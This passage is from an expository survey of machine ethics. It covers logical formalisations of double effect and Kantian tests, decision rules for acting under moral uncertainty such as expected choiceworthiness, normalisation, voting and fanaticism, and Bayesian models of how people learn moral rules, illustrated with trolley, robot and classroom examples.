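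Singh suggests that programmers could write heuristics to identify morally relevant circumstances, or that a machine could learn to formulate maxims from data. Either way, much of the moral judgement would happen before the machine applied the logic.

### Double effect as five conditions

The doctrine of double effect also takes account of an agent's purposes, but it distinguishes harm that an agent uses as a means from harm the agent merely foresees. It can permit the second kind if the act does enough good. Philosophers often illustrate it with a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. In the switch case, a bystander can divert the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a heavy man into its path. Han, Saptawijaya and Pereira, in *Moral Reasoning Under Uncertainty*, cite evidence that people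 from many populations accept the diversion but not the push, although each saves five people and kills one.

In *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel turn the doctrine into conditions that a program can check. HERA, a software library for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents", requires a designer to model the situation by listing the possible acts and their consequences, assigning each a value, writing equations for what causes what, and stating what the agent intends. One event counts as a cause of another if both happen and the second would not have happened without the first.

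In the switch case, the one person dies if the bystander throws the switch, and the five die if not. Lindner and colleagues do not discuss the footbridge case, but their notation extends to it easily: the man dies if the bystander pushes him, and the five die unless the man dies.

| Condition | Switch | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| The act itself is good or neutral | Yes | Yes |
| The agent intends no bad consequence | Yes | Yes |
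| The agent intends some good consequence | Yes | Yes |
| No bad consequence is a means to a good one | Yes | No |
| The good outweighs the bad | Yes (5 − 1 = 4) | Yes (5 − 1 = 4) |

The two cases differ only on the condition about means. The trolley would still miss the five if the person on the side track survived, but in the model it would hit them if the man on the footbridge did not die.

That verdict depends on treating the collision and the man's death as a single event. Suppose the designer models them separately, so that the push puts the man on the track, and his presence there both stops the trolley and leads to his death. If the designer then removes only his death from the model, his body still stops the trolley and the five still survive. His death is no longer a means to anything, so the conditions permit the push. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Both models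 are accurate, and HERA has no rule for choosing between them.

The definition of cause produces another odd result. In one of HERA's examples, a boat will sink with four people aboard unless the crew throws the heaviest person into the sea. The conditions permit this because he would drown anyway if the boat sank, so throwing him overboard does not count as the cause of his death. By the same reasoning, shooting a man a moment before a falling piano would have killed him does not cause his death. Lindner and colleagues note that more elaborate definitions of causation exist but do not use them.

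Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and Selmer Bringsjord formalised the doctrine in a richer logic in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017). Their logic has operators for what agents believe, know and intend, and it represents events in time. The push is again impermissible because the harm is a means. They also propose using the logic to check the decisions of a separate AI system, even a neural network, as long as that system supplies certain information, such as its goals and predicted effects.

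A more basic objection is that intentions may not determine which acts are permissible. Saptawijaya and Pereira report the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view that people confuse whether an act is permissible with whether the agent decided on it in the right way. If the bystander throws the switch because he hates the man on the side track, he intends the death, so HERA's conditions forbid the act. Scanlon would say that the bystander did something permissible for a terrible reason. This seems right, since nobody would want a second bystander to switch the trolley back. Scanlon allows that intention affects permissibility in some cases, including threats and discrimination.

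### Inferring intentions with P-log

Even where intentions matter, an observer may have to infer them. Han and colleagues use P-log, a language that combines logical rules with probabilities, to model a jury that knows only that a man fell from a bridge and died, and that Ian was on the bridge at the time. Ian may have pushed him deliberately. But if Ian was running, or the bridge was slippery, he may have bumped into the man by accident. Each of these has a prior probability of 0.4. The program also contains the probability that the push was intentional in each of the four possible situations:

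| | Bridge dry | Bridge slippery |
|---|---|---|
| Ian not running | 0.97 | 0.45 |
| Ian running | 0.55 | 0.05 |

A logical rule returns "guilty" if the probability of an intentional push exceeds 0.95 and "not guilty" if it is below 0.6. If the jury knows that Ian was not running and the bridge was dry, the verdict is guilty. If it knows only that the bridge was dry, the program averages over whether Ian was running, which gives 0.6 × 0.97 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.80. The program returns no verdict in this case, which Han and colleagues interpret as a request for more evidence. If the jury knows only that the bridge was slippery, the probability is 0.29 and the verdict is not guilty.

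This is a sensible way to handle gaps in the evidence, but the program reveals little about Ian. When the jury knows both facts, the program only looks up a number its designers entered. The thresholds also make some verdicts sensitive to small changes in the inputs. With no evidence about either fact, the probability is 0.597 and Ian is not guilty. If the prior probability of a slippery bridge were 0.39 instead of 0.4, the result would be 0.602 and there would be no verdict.

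Han and colleagues also make the outcomes of the trolley cases uncertain. In their version of the switch case, the five people may help one another off the track. Each receives help with probability 0.6. Those who receive help die with probability 0.4, and the others certainly die, so each person's chance of dying is 0.64. The program calculates the probability that all five die, 0.64⁵ = 0.107, and multiplies it by five to get 0.54 deaths. Throwing the switch would kill one person, so the program recommends not throwing it.

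This calculation leaves out every case in which one to four of the people die. The expected number of deaths is 5 × 0.64 = 3.2, which is a strong reason to throw the switch. The program's rules are easy to read and it applies them correctly, but its designers chose the wrong event to count.

In another of their examples, the man who is pushed may take revenge on Ian, which counts as heavily as ten deaths. If the probability of revenge is 0.6, the program has Ian let five people die, even when pushing the man would certainly save them without killing him. Han and colleagues comment that the decision-maker's own safety comes first here, but this is only because of the weight they gave to revenge.

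### Judging a choice from each of its outcomes

Correct expected utilities would avoid the first of these mistakes, but they require a common scale for all outcomes. Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, reject that requirement. Their example is a choice between an apple and an even chance of a holiday in Hawaii. Almost everyone would choose the gamble, but nobody can say how many apples a holiday is worth, and a thousand more apples might not change anyone's mind.

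Strict prohibitions are hard to apply under uncertainty. A machine that must never take any risk of breaking a rule can hardly do anything. If it may take small risks, someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and if that limit rises with the benefits of the act, the system starts to resemble utilitarianism.

Kolker and colleagues at the University of Manchester instead implement a procedure by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. For each possible outcome, the machine checks whether its choice would still be defensible in hindsight. Someone who loses the coin toss is disappointed but can defend the gamble as reasonable, while someone who took the apple has to admit giving up a good chance of something far better.

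In the program, an outcome of one act can attack an outcome of another only if the answer to both of these questions is yes:

- Did the attacked outcome violate a moral principle that the attacking outcome did not?
- Was the act that led to the attacked outcome also more likely to violate that principle?

For utilitarianism, the questions become whether the attacking outcome had greater utility than the one it attacks and whether the act that led to it had at least as much expected utility as the other act. The machine chooses an act with no attacked outcomes. If every act has an attacked outcome, it chooses the one whose unattacked outcomes have the highest total probability.

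The test case is a university library system that can recommend a book to a student on the night before an exam. Its only evidence that the book is useful comes from examining other students' borrowing records. The student passes with probability 0.54 if the system recommends the book and 0.3 if it does not. A recommendation carries a 0.05 chance that the other students find out that the system examined their records.

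If only passing matters, the system recommends the book. It also recommends the book if discovery is as bad as passing is good, since the expected utility is then 0.54 − 0.05 = 0.49. If discovery is five times as bad, the expected utility falls to 0.29 and the system stays silent. Maximising expected utility would produce the same choices, because when there is a single utility scale and one act has the highest expected utility, the second question protects that act from every attack.

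The procedure departs from expected utility when Kolker and colleagues add a prohibition on misusing personal data. Recommending the book always violates the prohibition, so all its outcomes come under attack. Staying silent is open to attack only if the student fails, which has a probability of 0.7. The unattacked outcomes therefore have a total probability of 0 for recommending and 0.3 for staying silent. The system stays silent, and no one has to set a value for privacy relative to passing the exam.

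Designers can also rank some benefits as immeasurably greater than others, so that no number of apples outweighs a holiday. But this ranking ignores how small the chance of the greater benefit is. Kolker and colleagues admit that a machine using it would give up a lifetime's supply of apples for a tiny chance of a holiday, and they conclude that expected utility clearly has a role.

### Proofs about hand-written descriptions

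Logic lets designers find mistakes in a theory before they build anything with it. With a tool that searches for counterexamples, Singh confirmed that Kant's test does not already follow from the underlying deontic logic and that adding it creates no contradiction. She also showed that the test becomes inconsistent if it covers maxims such as "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast in order to eat breakfast". She had to exclude maxims whose circumstances already contain the act or the goal, a restriction she did not find in the philosophical literature.

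In another of HERA's examples, a care robot falsely tells an elderly man that it will end up in a junkyard unless he exercises. He believes this, exercises and becomes healthier. The utilitarian principle permits the lie, but the principle of double effect forbids it because the man's false belief is the means to his health. Lindner and colleagues' robot, IMMANUEL, can state this specific reason aloud, so a listener who disagrees knows which condition to question.

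An explanation of this kind covers only the facts in the program. Singh's system proves that it is permissible to lie to a murderer who comes to the door looking for a victim. Korsgaard defends the same conclusion with an argument about what the murderer is hiding and what he would believe. Singh included assumptions about belief to represent that argument, but notes that the proof does not use them because they are too weak to support a prohibition. The lie is permissible because nothing in the program counts against it, so a program with fewer facts may permit more acts.

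People still write almost all of these facts by hand. Lindner and colleagues list this as a limitation of HERA, and Kolker and colleagues give their program a finished list of outcomes and probabilities. Logics expressive enough for realistic cases can also make proofs slow or impossible to complete.

Upreti, Ciupa and Belle (2025), in *Towards Developing Ethical Reasoners*, propose a more general design, in which a machine assigns probabilities to the facts of a situation, weights its moral aims according to those facts and then maximises expected utility. The design is a specification, not yet a working system, and it contains an error. It requires the probabilities of the facts to add up to 1, which makes sense only if exactly one of them is true, but in the paper's medical example a patient can both be in critical condition and have a history of heart disease.

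Singh illustrates the gap with a military drone deciding whether to bomb a weapons factory beside a hospital. Before the system can prove anything, something has to turn the drone's data into a maxim. If that maxim mentions the factory but omits the hospital, Isabelle can check every step of the proof and find no error.

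## Choosing when credence is divided among moral theories, 2014 to 2026

Singh's drone would apply Kant's test even if its designers thought Kant was probably wrong. Designers who are unsure which theory is right need some way to take that doubt into account. The most influential proposal comes from William MacAskill's 2014 doctoral thesis, and MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord develop it at book length in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). They begin with the example of Alice, who can spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Alice knows all the relevant facts about the meal and the nets, but she doesn't know how much she owes to distant strangers, and she couldn't find out by learning more about malaria.

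The choiceworthiness of an option is how strongly a given moral theory favours it. Maximising expected choiceworthiness means choosing the option *A* with the highest value of

EC(A) = Σ C(Tᵢ) · CWᵢ(A), summed over all theories Tᵢ,

where C(Tᵢ) is the credence in theory Tᵢ and CWᵢ(A) is the choiceworthiness of *A* according to that theory. This is the formula for expected utility with theories in place of outcomes.

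Suppose Maya has promised to help a friend move house, then gets the chance to spend the same day working at an understaffed vaccination clinic. Her credence is 0.6 in a theory of duty that slightly favours keeping the promise and 0.4 in a theory of welfare that strongly favours the clinic.

| Theory | Credence | Keep the promise | Go to the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.6 | 10 | 8 |
| Welfare | 0.4 | 0 | 20 |
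| Expected choiceworthiness | | 6 | 12.8 |

Maya should go to the clinic. She finds the duty theory more likely, but it favors helping her friend by only 2 points, while the welfare theory favors the clinic by 20.

### Following the most likely theory

Maya could instead follow the theory in which she has the highest credence. MacAskill and colleagues object that her choices would then depend on how finely she divides the theories. Under this rule, someone with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a rival theory that forbids killing would kill one person to save ten. Suppose she then learns that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions, and gives each a credence of 0.3. The rival theory now has her highest credence, so she must let the ten die, even though both versions of utilitarianism still require saving them.

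The philosophers Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman reply that two theories count as one for a person who is certain that they will never disagree about a choice she faces. But theories that agree about today's choice usually disagree about another. MacAskill and colleagues imagine a person with a credence of 0.02 in utilitarianism and 0.01 in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. All 98 versions favour an equal distribution today, but they disagree in a few rare cases, so they count as 98 theories. The person must therefore follow utilitarianism, despite having a combined credence of 0.98 in prioritarianism.

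Choosing the option most likely to be right avoids this problem, because splitting a theory does not change the total credence behind an option. This rule still ignores how much is at stake. Susan, another of the book's characters, thinks there is a 50% chance that a chimpanzee's welfare matters morally, and she has three ways to use a medicine. Option A is permissible if the chimpanzee doesn't matter and extremely wrong if it does. The reverse is true of option C. Option B is slightly wrong in both cases. MacAskill and colleagues recommend B, even though Susan is certain it is wrong, because A and C each have a 50% chance of being extremely wrong.

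Their main argument for expected choiceworthiness is that people should treat moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty. It makes sense to assign probabilities to moral claims even if moral truths, unlike the weather, could not have been otherwise. Mathematical truths could not have been otherwise either, yet someone who hasn't worked out the 1,000th digit of π should pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the digit is 7.

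People may not know whether their uncertainty is factual or moral. Suppose a woman is sure that she must not eat a person, in the moral sense of "person", but is unsure whether chickens are persons. Her doubt may be factual, about what chickens can experience, or moral, about what it takes to be a person. If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, she would have to find out which kind she had before she could decide whether to eat chicken.

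This is a good argument against ignoring moral doubt, but it supports the formula only if the stakes can be compared across theories, and MacAskill and colleagues restrict their claim to such cases. The argument also assumes that there is a correct theory to be uncertain about. Boddington, Millican and Wooldridge, in *Editor's Introduction*, object that many moral theorists will dispute this picture, which resembles the search for scientific truth. They add that the method suits consequentialists, who compromise more readily than absolutists.

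In a 2017 paper, Kyle Bogosian proposed building moral uncertainty into machines. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki, 2023) restates his two reasons. Moral disagreement makes it hard for engineers, policymakers and philosophers to cooperate, and when opinion is spread over many theories, any single theory is unlikely to be right. The second reason is easy to overstate, because hedging makes a machine less likely to do something terrible but not always more likely to act rightly, as Susan's certain but slight wrong shows. Boddington and colleagues, who introduced Bogosian's paper, point out that designers could also keep a human involved in the machine's decisions.

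### Putting theories on one scale

Suppose Maya's duty theory scored her options at 100 and 80 instead of 10 and 8. It would still favour the promise by the same ratio, but the totals would now be 60 for the promise and 56 for the clinic, so Maya should help her friend. Adding 1,000 to both of the theory's scores would not change the choice, since it would raise both totals equally. The choice depends only on the unit in which the theory scores options, and nothing in the theory's advice fixes that unit. Good's utilitarian machine faced the same problem with people's utilities.

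Sometimes a case on which both sides agree can be used to compare the stakes under two moral views. Peter Singer argues that keeping money that could save people in extreme poverty is as wrong as walking past a drowning child. MacAskill and colleagues estimate how much credence in this view would make it right to give. They put the cost of saving a life through an effective charity at about $3,200. It would clearly be wrong to let a child drown to save that sum, and they think it would still be wrong if the money bought the child only a one-in-ten chance of survival. They are less sure at one in a hundred. The stakes are therefore at least ten times higher if Singer is right than if he is wrong, but perhaps less than a hundred times higher. On these rough figures, someone with a credence of at least 0.1 in Singer's view should give, and someone with a credence below 0.01 may keep the money.

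The estimate works because Singer and his critics both condemn letting the child drown. Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, argues more generally that comparisons between theories must be based on the theories' content, including their explanations of why things are valuable. Two versions of utilitarianism that differ only about chimpanzees presumably assign the same value to a human life, which gives them a common unit. A theory of welfare and a theory of absolute duties may have no such unit.

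MacAskill and colleagues defend variance normalisation for theories that share no unit. The machine subtracts each theory's average score from all its scores, then divides the results by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread. Every theory's scores then have the same spread, and multiplying a theory's original scores by ten doesn't change its normalised scores.

The result depends heavily on which options go into the calculation. If Maya includes only the promise and the clinic, the duty theory's scores become +1 and −1 and the welfare theory's become −1 and +1, so the original gaps of 2 and 20 points become equal. The promise gets 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and the clinic gets −0.2, so Maya should help her friend. With just two options, this method always picks the one with more credence behind it, so it ignores the stakes, just as choosing the option most likely to be right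 does.

Bogosian therefore suggested calculating the spread over a broad set of representative actions, which would show whether a particular choice matters by a theory's own standards. Takeshita and colleagues implemented his procedure with three language models, but they found such a set hard to select and used only the options under consideration.

Some theories rank options without scoring them. For these, Bogosian's procedure scores each option by the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. With three options, the best gets 2, the middle one 0 and the worst −2. The middle option gets 0 even if it is nearly as good as the best.

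Bargaining also avoids a common unit. One can treat the theories as negotiators and ask how much each would gain from an option, compared with what happens if they fail to agree. The mathematician John Nash's solution to bargaining problems chooses the option with the largest product of gains, and credences can enter as exponents:

(duty theory's gain)^0.6 × (welfare theory's gain)^0.4.

Suppose Maya could also help her friend in the morning and go to the clinic in the afternoon. If the gains from keeping the promise, going to the clinic and splitting the day are 10, 0 and 8 under the duty theory and 0, 10 and 7 under the welfare theory, only splitting the day has a product above zero. Changing a theory's unit multiplies every product by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. But the gains must be measured from a starting point, which is what happens if there is no agreement. Countries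 that fail to agree on a treaty carry on without one, but it is unclear what failing to agree would mean for two theories between which Maya divides her credence. If it meant following the duty theory, the welfare theory would have a much weaker bargaining position than if it meant tossing a coin.

### Learning agents in trolley problems

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) replaced the single reward with a separate choiceworthiness function for each moral theory. Philosophers usually discuss choices between whole outcomes, but a learning agent takes many small steps, and the value of each step depends on the steps that follow. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore score a step under each theory by the total choiceworthiness expected if the agent takes that step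 and then follows the policy that compromises among the theories. Under utilitarianism, for example, walking towards a switch should have little value if the agent will never use the switch under the compromise policy.

The agents move around small grids based on the trolley problem, with *X* people on the main track and one on the side track. An agent diverts the trolley by standing on the switch in time. The utilitarian function subtracts a point for each person harmed, while the deontological function counts only harm the agent causes.

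Ecoffet and Lehman tested two ways of combining the theories. In Nash voting, each theory has a voter with the same budget of votes for an episode. At each step, the voters cast some of their votes for or against the available actions, and the agent takes the action with the highest credence-weighted total. The voters learn their strategies by competing with one another. Nash voting differs from Nash's bargaining solution because the voters never have to reach an agreement.

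In the basic trolley problem, the theory with more credence won however many people were on the track. Saving votes had no benefit, so each theory used its whole budget on its preferred action. When the agent faced two trolley problems in a row, without knowing how many people the second would threaten, the theories sometimes saved votes for the second, and the number of people at risk began to affect the outcome.

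Another environment also lets the agent push a large man into the trolley's path, and the other track now has two people on it.

| | Push the man | Divert to the two | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

If *X* is 10, diverting the trolley is an obvious compromise, since it is nearly the best option under both utilitarianism and deontology. Nash voting almost never chose it. Bogosian's scores for rankings would not single it out either, because all three options tie at zero when the credences are equal.

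Their other method, variance voting, did choose the compromise when the credences were similar. It takes each theory's scores as they are, so a mild preference cannot be exaggerated, and normalises them by the average variance over all the situations that the agent encounters. Because of this averaging, the stakes affect the choice. Suppose the basic trolley threatens two people in half of the episodes and ten in the other half. Considering only the moment of choice, the agent diverts the trolley from ten people if its credence in utilitarianism is above 0.42, but it needs a credence above 0.86 to divert it from two.

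Variance voting has a different flaw, which is that adding an option no theory would choose can change the decision. When Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action, which scores −300 for utilitarianism and −10 for deontology, the agent did nothing in many cases where it had previously diverted the trolley. The doomsday action widens the spread of the utilitarian scores far more than that of the deontological ones, so after normalisation the difference between one death and ten looks small. In the example above, the credence in utilitarianism needed to save the ten rises from 0.42 to 0.78. Designers could delete an option that every theory ranks last, but Ecoffet and Lehman see no obvious way to extend this fix to more complicated cases.

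They relate the problem to a theorem that Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. It rules out any voting method, other than letting one voter decide everything, that has both of these properties:

- It never chooses an option if every voter prefers some other available option.
- Adding a new option never changes the choice between the old ones.

Variance voting has the first property, so it must lack the second. The doomsday action did not affect Nash voting, but Ecoffet and Lehman suspect, though they have not proved, that Nash voting lacks the first property. Expected choiceworthiness has both because it relies on a common scale, which voting methods do not use.

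These experiments show how the rules behave and expose flaws that are hard to see in a general description. They are much weaker evidence of how a moral machine would perform, because the grids are tiny and the researchers wrote every score by hand. Nash voting was often unstable in training. Ecoffet and Lehman also suggest, without testing it, that one theory's votes could steer the agent into situations that force a rival theory to use up its own.

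### Fanaticism

Suppose Maya moves 0.001 of her credence from the duty theory to a strict theory on which breaking a promise is a catastrophe. On the strict theory, keeping the promise has a value of 1,000,000 and going to the clinic has a value of 0.

- Keep the promise: 0.599 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,005.99
- Go to the clinic: 0.599 × 8 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.001 × 0 = 12.79

Maya should now keep her promise, and a credence of seven in a million in the strict theory would have been enough. This is the problem of fanaticism, in which a theory with very little credence determines the choice because the stakes are enormous if it is true. If Maya then gives a credence of 0.0011 to another extreme theory, on which missing the clinic is equally catastrophic, she should go to the clinic after all. The decision now depends on a difference of one in ten thousand between two credences that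 nobody could estimate so precisely, and the theories that hold almost all of her credence no longer affect it.

Variance normalisation over her two options would reduce the strict theory's million points to the same size as the other theories' scores. But if more really is at stake under some theories, normalising discards that difference. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, give the example of torture, which international law forbids whatever the consequences. They keep the common scale and change how the machine averages the scores.

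In their example, a firefighting robot can reach only one of two rooms. The right-hand room contains a person who has collapsed, and the left-hand room has a 50 per cent chance of containing four people. If the robot goes left, one person will certainly die, and if it goes right, the expected number of deaths is two. But the robot's version of deontology gives it a nearly absolute duty to save a person it can see is in danger.

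| | Credence | Go left | Go right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.99 | −1 | −2 |
| Deontology | 0.01 | −10,000 | −1,000 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | −100.99 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right, although 99 per cent of its credence favours going left.

Szabo and colleagues define a rule as fanatical at level *k* if, for any initial set of theories and options, someone could add theories with a combined credence of at most *k* that determine the ranking even when it conflicts with the other theories. They prove that maximising expected choiceworthiness is fanatical at every level, however small, because a theory can always determine the ranking if the differences between its scores are large enough.

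One of their remedies is a trimmed mean. For each option, the machine discards the lowest-scoring theories, up to a combined credence of *k*, does the same with the highest-scoring ones, and averages the remaining scores. With *k* at 0.1, the firefighting robot ignores deontology and goes left, and Maya ignores the strict theory and goes to the clinic. The method is fanatical only above level *k*.

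Their other remedy is to choose the option with the highest median score, which is not fanatical at any level below one half. Under this rule, the robot also goes left, but Maya should keep her promise, with or without the strict theory. The duty theory has more than half of her credence, so its scores of 10 and 8 are the medians, and the welfare theory's 20 points have no effect. Szabo and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and favour moderate trimming as a compromise.

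Even with moderate trimming, a mildly bad score may affect the decision more than a very bad one. A theory with a credence of 0.09 can influence the decision as long as its scores fall between those of other theories, but if it gives an option a much worse score than any other theory does, the machine discards that score. This makes sense if very bad scores are usually errors of scale, but not if some of them are correct.

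### Credences that change with the situation

Szabo and Modgil (2025) argue in *Accounting for Context* that a machine should also adjust its credences to its circumstances. In their version of the firefighting example, a robot in a burning hospital in a country under blockade can save either an unconscious patient in one room or a store of insulin in another. If the blockade continues, many diabetics may die without the insulin. The robot predicts that the blockade will continue, but with more time and computing power it would have concluded that the blockade will probably end soon. The deontological rule, which is to fight fires where someone is in immediate danger, does not depend on this forecast.

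Szabo and Modgil multiply the credence in each theory by a factor between 0 and 1 for how well the theory copes with the situation, then rescale the results to add up to 1. The robot starts with credences of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology. The factor for utilitarianism's verdict on the insulin is 0.1, and every other factor is 1. For the insulin, the products are 0.06 and 0.4, which rescale to 0.13 and 0.87. For the patient, the credences remain 0.6 and 0.4. A more cautious version uses the smaller of the credence and the factor instead of their product, which gives 0.2 and 0.8 for the insulin after rescaling.

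In their first worked example, the robot saves the patient with or without the cautious adjustment. The insulin scores 1 under utilitarianism and 0 under deontology, while the patient scores 0 and 3. With the original credences, the totals are 0.6 for the insulin and 1.2 for the patient. The adjustment lowers the insulin's total to 0.2.

Their second example is more troubling. It replaces deontology with two-level utilitarianism, which follows established rules where they exist and calculates consequences where they don't. This theory has a rule about saving lives that covers the patient, but no rule about insulin. Time pressure therefore affects only its verdict on the insulin, whereas it affects both verdicts of ordinary act utilitarianism.

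| | Credence for insulin | Score for insulin | Credence for patient | Score for patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

Both theories favour the insulin, but the robot saves the patient.

Szabo and Modgil defend this result as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found within separate groups reverses when the groups are combined. Women once had a lower overall admission rate than men at the University of California, Berkeley, largely because more of them applied to departments that rejected most applicants. Yet four of the six largest departments admitted women at a higher rate than men. But the comparison seems to count against the robot, because Berkeley's overall figure was a misleading guide to how departments treated women, and the departmental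 figures were more trustworthy. By analogy, the robot should trust the theories' unanimous preference over the combined total.

The reversal also depends on each theory's zero point. Subtracting 3 from both of two-level utilitarianism's scores keeps the insulin one point ahead under that theory, but the totals become 1 for the insulin and 0 for the patient, so the robot now saves the insulin. Ordinary expected choiceworthiness avoids this problem because it uses the same credences for every option.

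A robot without time to compute outcomes has reason to be cautious about its forecasts, but not to doubt utilitarianism, which can handle uncertainty about facts by using probabilities. Suppose the insulin would save 30 lives if the blockade continued and none if it ended. A utilitarian would then choose the insulin only if the probability of a continued blockade were above one in 30. If the robot's forecast is unreliable, the robot should adjust that probability.

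### Truth or public support

The adjusted numbers cannot be credences in a theory's truth. The robot assigns utilitarianism 0.13 when it considers the insulin and 0.6 when it considers the patient, but the theory can't be more likely to be true in one case than in the other. The adjustment multiplies and rescales as Bayes' rule does, but its factor of 0.1 is not a likelihood. A robot is equally likely to run short of time whether utilitarianism is true or false, so the shortage is not evidence for or against the theory.

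Szabo and Modgil say they use credences as a proxy for the proportion of people who support each theory. The adjusted numbers don't fit that description either, since a fire in a hospital does not change how many people support utilitarianism. These numbers measure how far the robot should rely on each verdict in the circumstances. That may be a useful quantity, but the argument from the digits of π is no reason to put it into the formula for expected choiceworthiness.

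Other projects also base their weights on opinion. Takeshita and colleagues weight their three theories equally because a survey found roughly equal support for them among philosophers. *Computer Says I Don't Know* (Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus, 2021) represents a society's moral disagreement by dividing people into a few classes with different moral preferences.

The appropriate rule depends on whether the numbers measure how likely each theory is to be true or how much public support it has. Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, distinguishes three kinds of solution: those that apply a moral theory, those that seek a compromise between people, and those that treat people's disagreement as evidence about the moral truth. Szabo and colleagues object to fanaticism largely on democratic grounds, because a robot should not obey 1 per cent of its stakeholders and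 ignore the other 99 per cent. The objection is weaker if the 1 per cent is the chance that an act is a moral catastrophe, since people sensibly insure their homes against less likely disasters. Boddington and colleagues suspect that a procedure for choosing between theories is a political way of settling the claims of their supporters. If 60 per cent of a hospital's staff held Maya's duty theory and 40 per cent her welfare theory, it might be fair for the two groups to take turns deciding. But Maya is one person trying to do the right thing on one particular Saturday, and fairness gives her no reason to alternate between her theories.

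## Bayesian models of how people learn values and rules, 2016 to 2018

Children start with much less than Maya, who already has two worked-out theories and only has to choose between their verdicts. They hear a few rules, mostly about particular acts, and watch adults make choices without seeing the reasons. Yet they come to draw fine moral distinctions and apply them to new situations. Some researchers explain this by emotional reactions, and others by an innate moral grammar like the one Noam Chomsky proposed for language. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, argue instead that people infer the distinctions from evidence, using the same kind of statistical reasoning that helps them learn what words mean.

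### Working out how far a rule reaches

Suppose a teacher tells a new pupil about three children who broke a rule. One drew on the classroom wall, one threw paint at it and one wiped muddy hands on it. The rule might be narrow and forbid children to dirty the wall. Or it might be wide and require them to keep the wall clean, in which case a child who walks past a stain without cleaning it also breaks the rule. Say that the narrow rule covers 4 kinds of case, and the wide rule covers those 4 and 8 others. If the teacher's examples are a random sample of violations, each has a probability of 1/4 under the narrow rule and 1/12 under the wide one, so the likelihoods of all three examples are in the ratio

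(1/4)³ : (1/12)³ = 27 : 1.

A pupil with no initial preference should give the narrow rule a credence of 27/28, or about 0.96, even though both rules fit everything the teacher said. By the size principle, among hypotheses that fit the evidence, the one that covers the fewest cases gains the most support, and its advantage grows with each example. If a single child got in trouble for ignoring a stain, that would rule out the narrow rule.

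May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, explains the principle with dice. A friend picks one of several dice, with 6 to 10 sides, and rolls it twelve times without getting anything above 5. Any of the dice could produce these rolls, but they would be an odd coincidence with the ten-sided one. If she has one die of each size and picked at random, the probability that she rolled the six-sided die is 0.83.

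*Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post, describes how Nichols and colleagues tested whether people reason like this. Participants read examples of people breaking an unfamiliar rule and then judged new cases. If every example described someone causing an outcome, participants extended the rule to other acts with similar outcomes, but not to failures to prevent such outcomes. They applied it to such failures only if the examples included some.

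Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, call a rule act-based if it prohibits intentionally producing an outcome but not allowing it. They report that participants in the 2016 experiments inferred an act-based rule from just one example of a violation. The size principle alone does not easily explain this, because in the classroom one example favours the narrow rule by only 3 to 1. The participants probably expected the rule to be act-based before they read anything.

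Ayars and Nichols suggest that this expectation is an overhypothesis, a belief about what rules are generally like that people form from the rules they already know, though it might instead be innate. Suppose a child starts with no view about what proportion of rules are act-based, then learns ten rules, nine of them act-based. The odds that the next rule is act-based are then about 5 to 1, and one suitable example raises them to 15 to 1, a credence of 0.94.

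Three further experiments support the idea. Participants who had just learned three rules against allowing an outcome were more likely to interpret a new rule the same way than participants who had learned three act-based rules. Learning three rules against allowing an outcome also had more effect than learning one. In the last experiment, reading about laws that punish accidents made people more inclined to think that a new rule covered accidents too. These results show that evidence can change the expectation, but not that evidence created it, since an innate bias could also be adjustable. Three rules made a difference even to adults who already knew hundreds, perhaps because they treated the rules in the experiment as a separate group that followed its own pattern.

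The size principle assumes that examples are a random sample of violations, which is doubtful for the examples children hear. May notes that adults in recorded conversations often tell children only what they should or shouldn't do. A learner who applies the size principle takes the lack of examples about allowing harm as evidence that allowing harm breaks no rule. But a teacher will notice a child throwing paint and hardly ever notice one failing to clean up. If the teacher would give only acts as examples under either rule, each example has a probability of 1/4 under both, and the ratio of 27 to 1 becomes 1 to 1. A careful learner would have to consider why adults mention the cases they do.

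In his book *Rational rules*, Nichols extends the account to other distinctions. Intended harms are a subset of foreseen harms, so a child who hears only about intended harms should infer a rule that covers only those. The same reasoning can lead a child to think that a rule against stealing protects only members of the community. May replies that many everyday wrongs are omissions or side effects, such as unpaid debts, unanswered emails and forgotten birthdays. He argues that a theory of moral learning must explain the wide rules against these wrongs as fully as it explains narrow rules. Nichols's account can do so if learners encounter enough examples of people being blamed for omissions, but whether they do is an empirical question.

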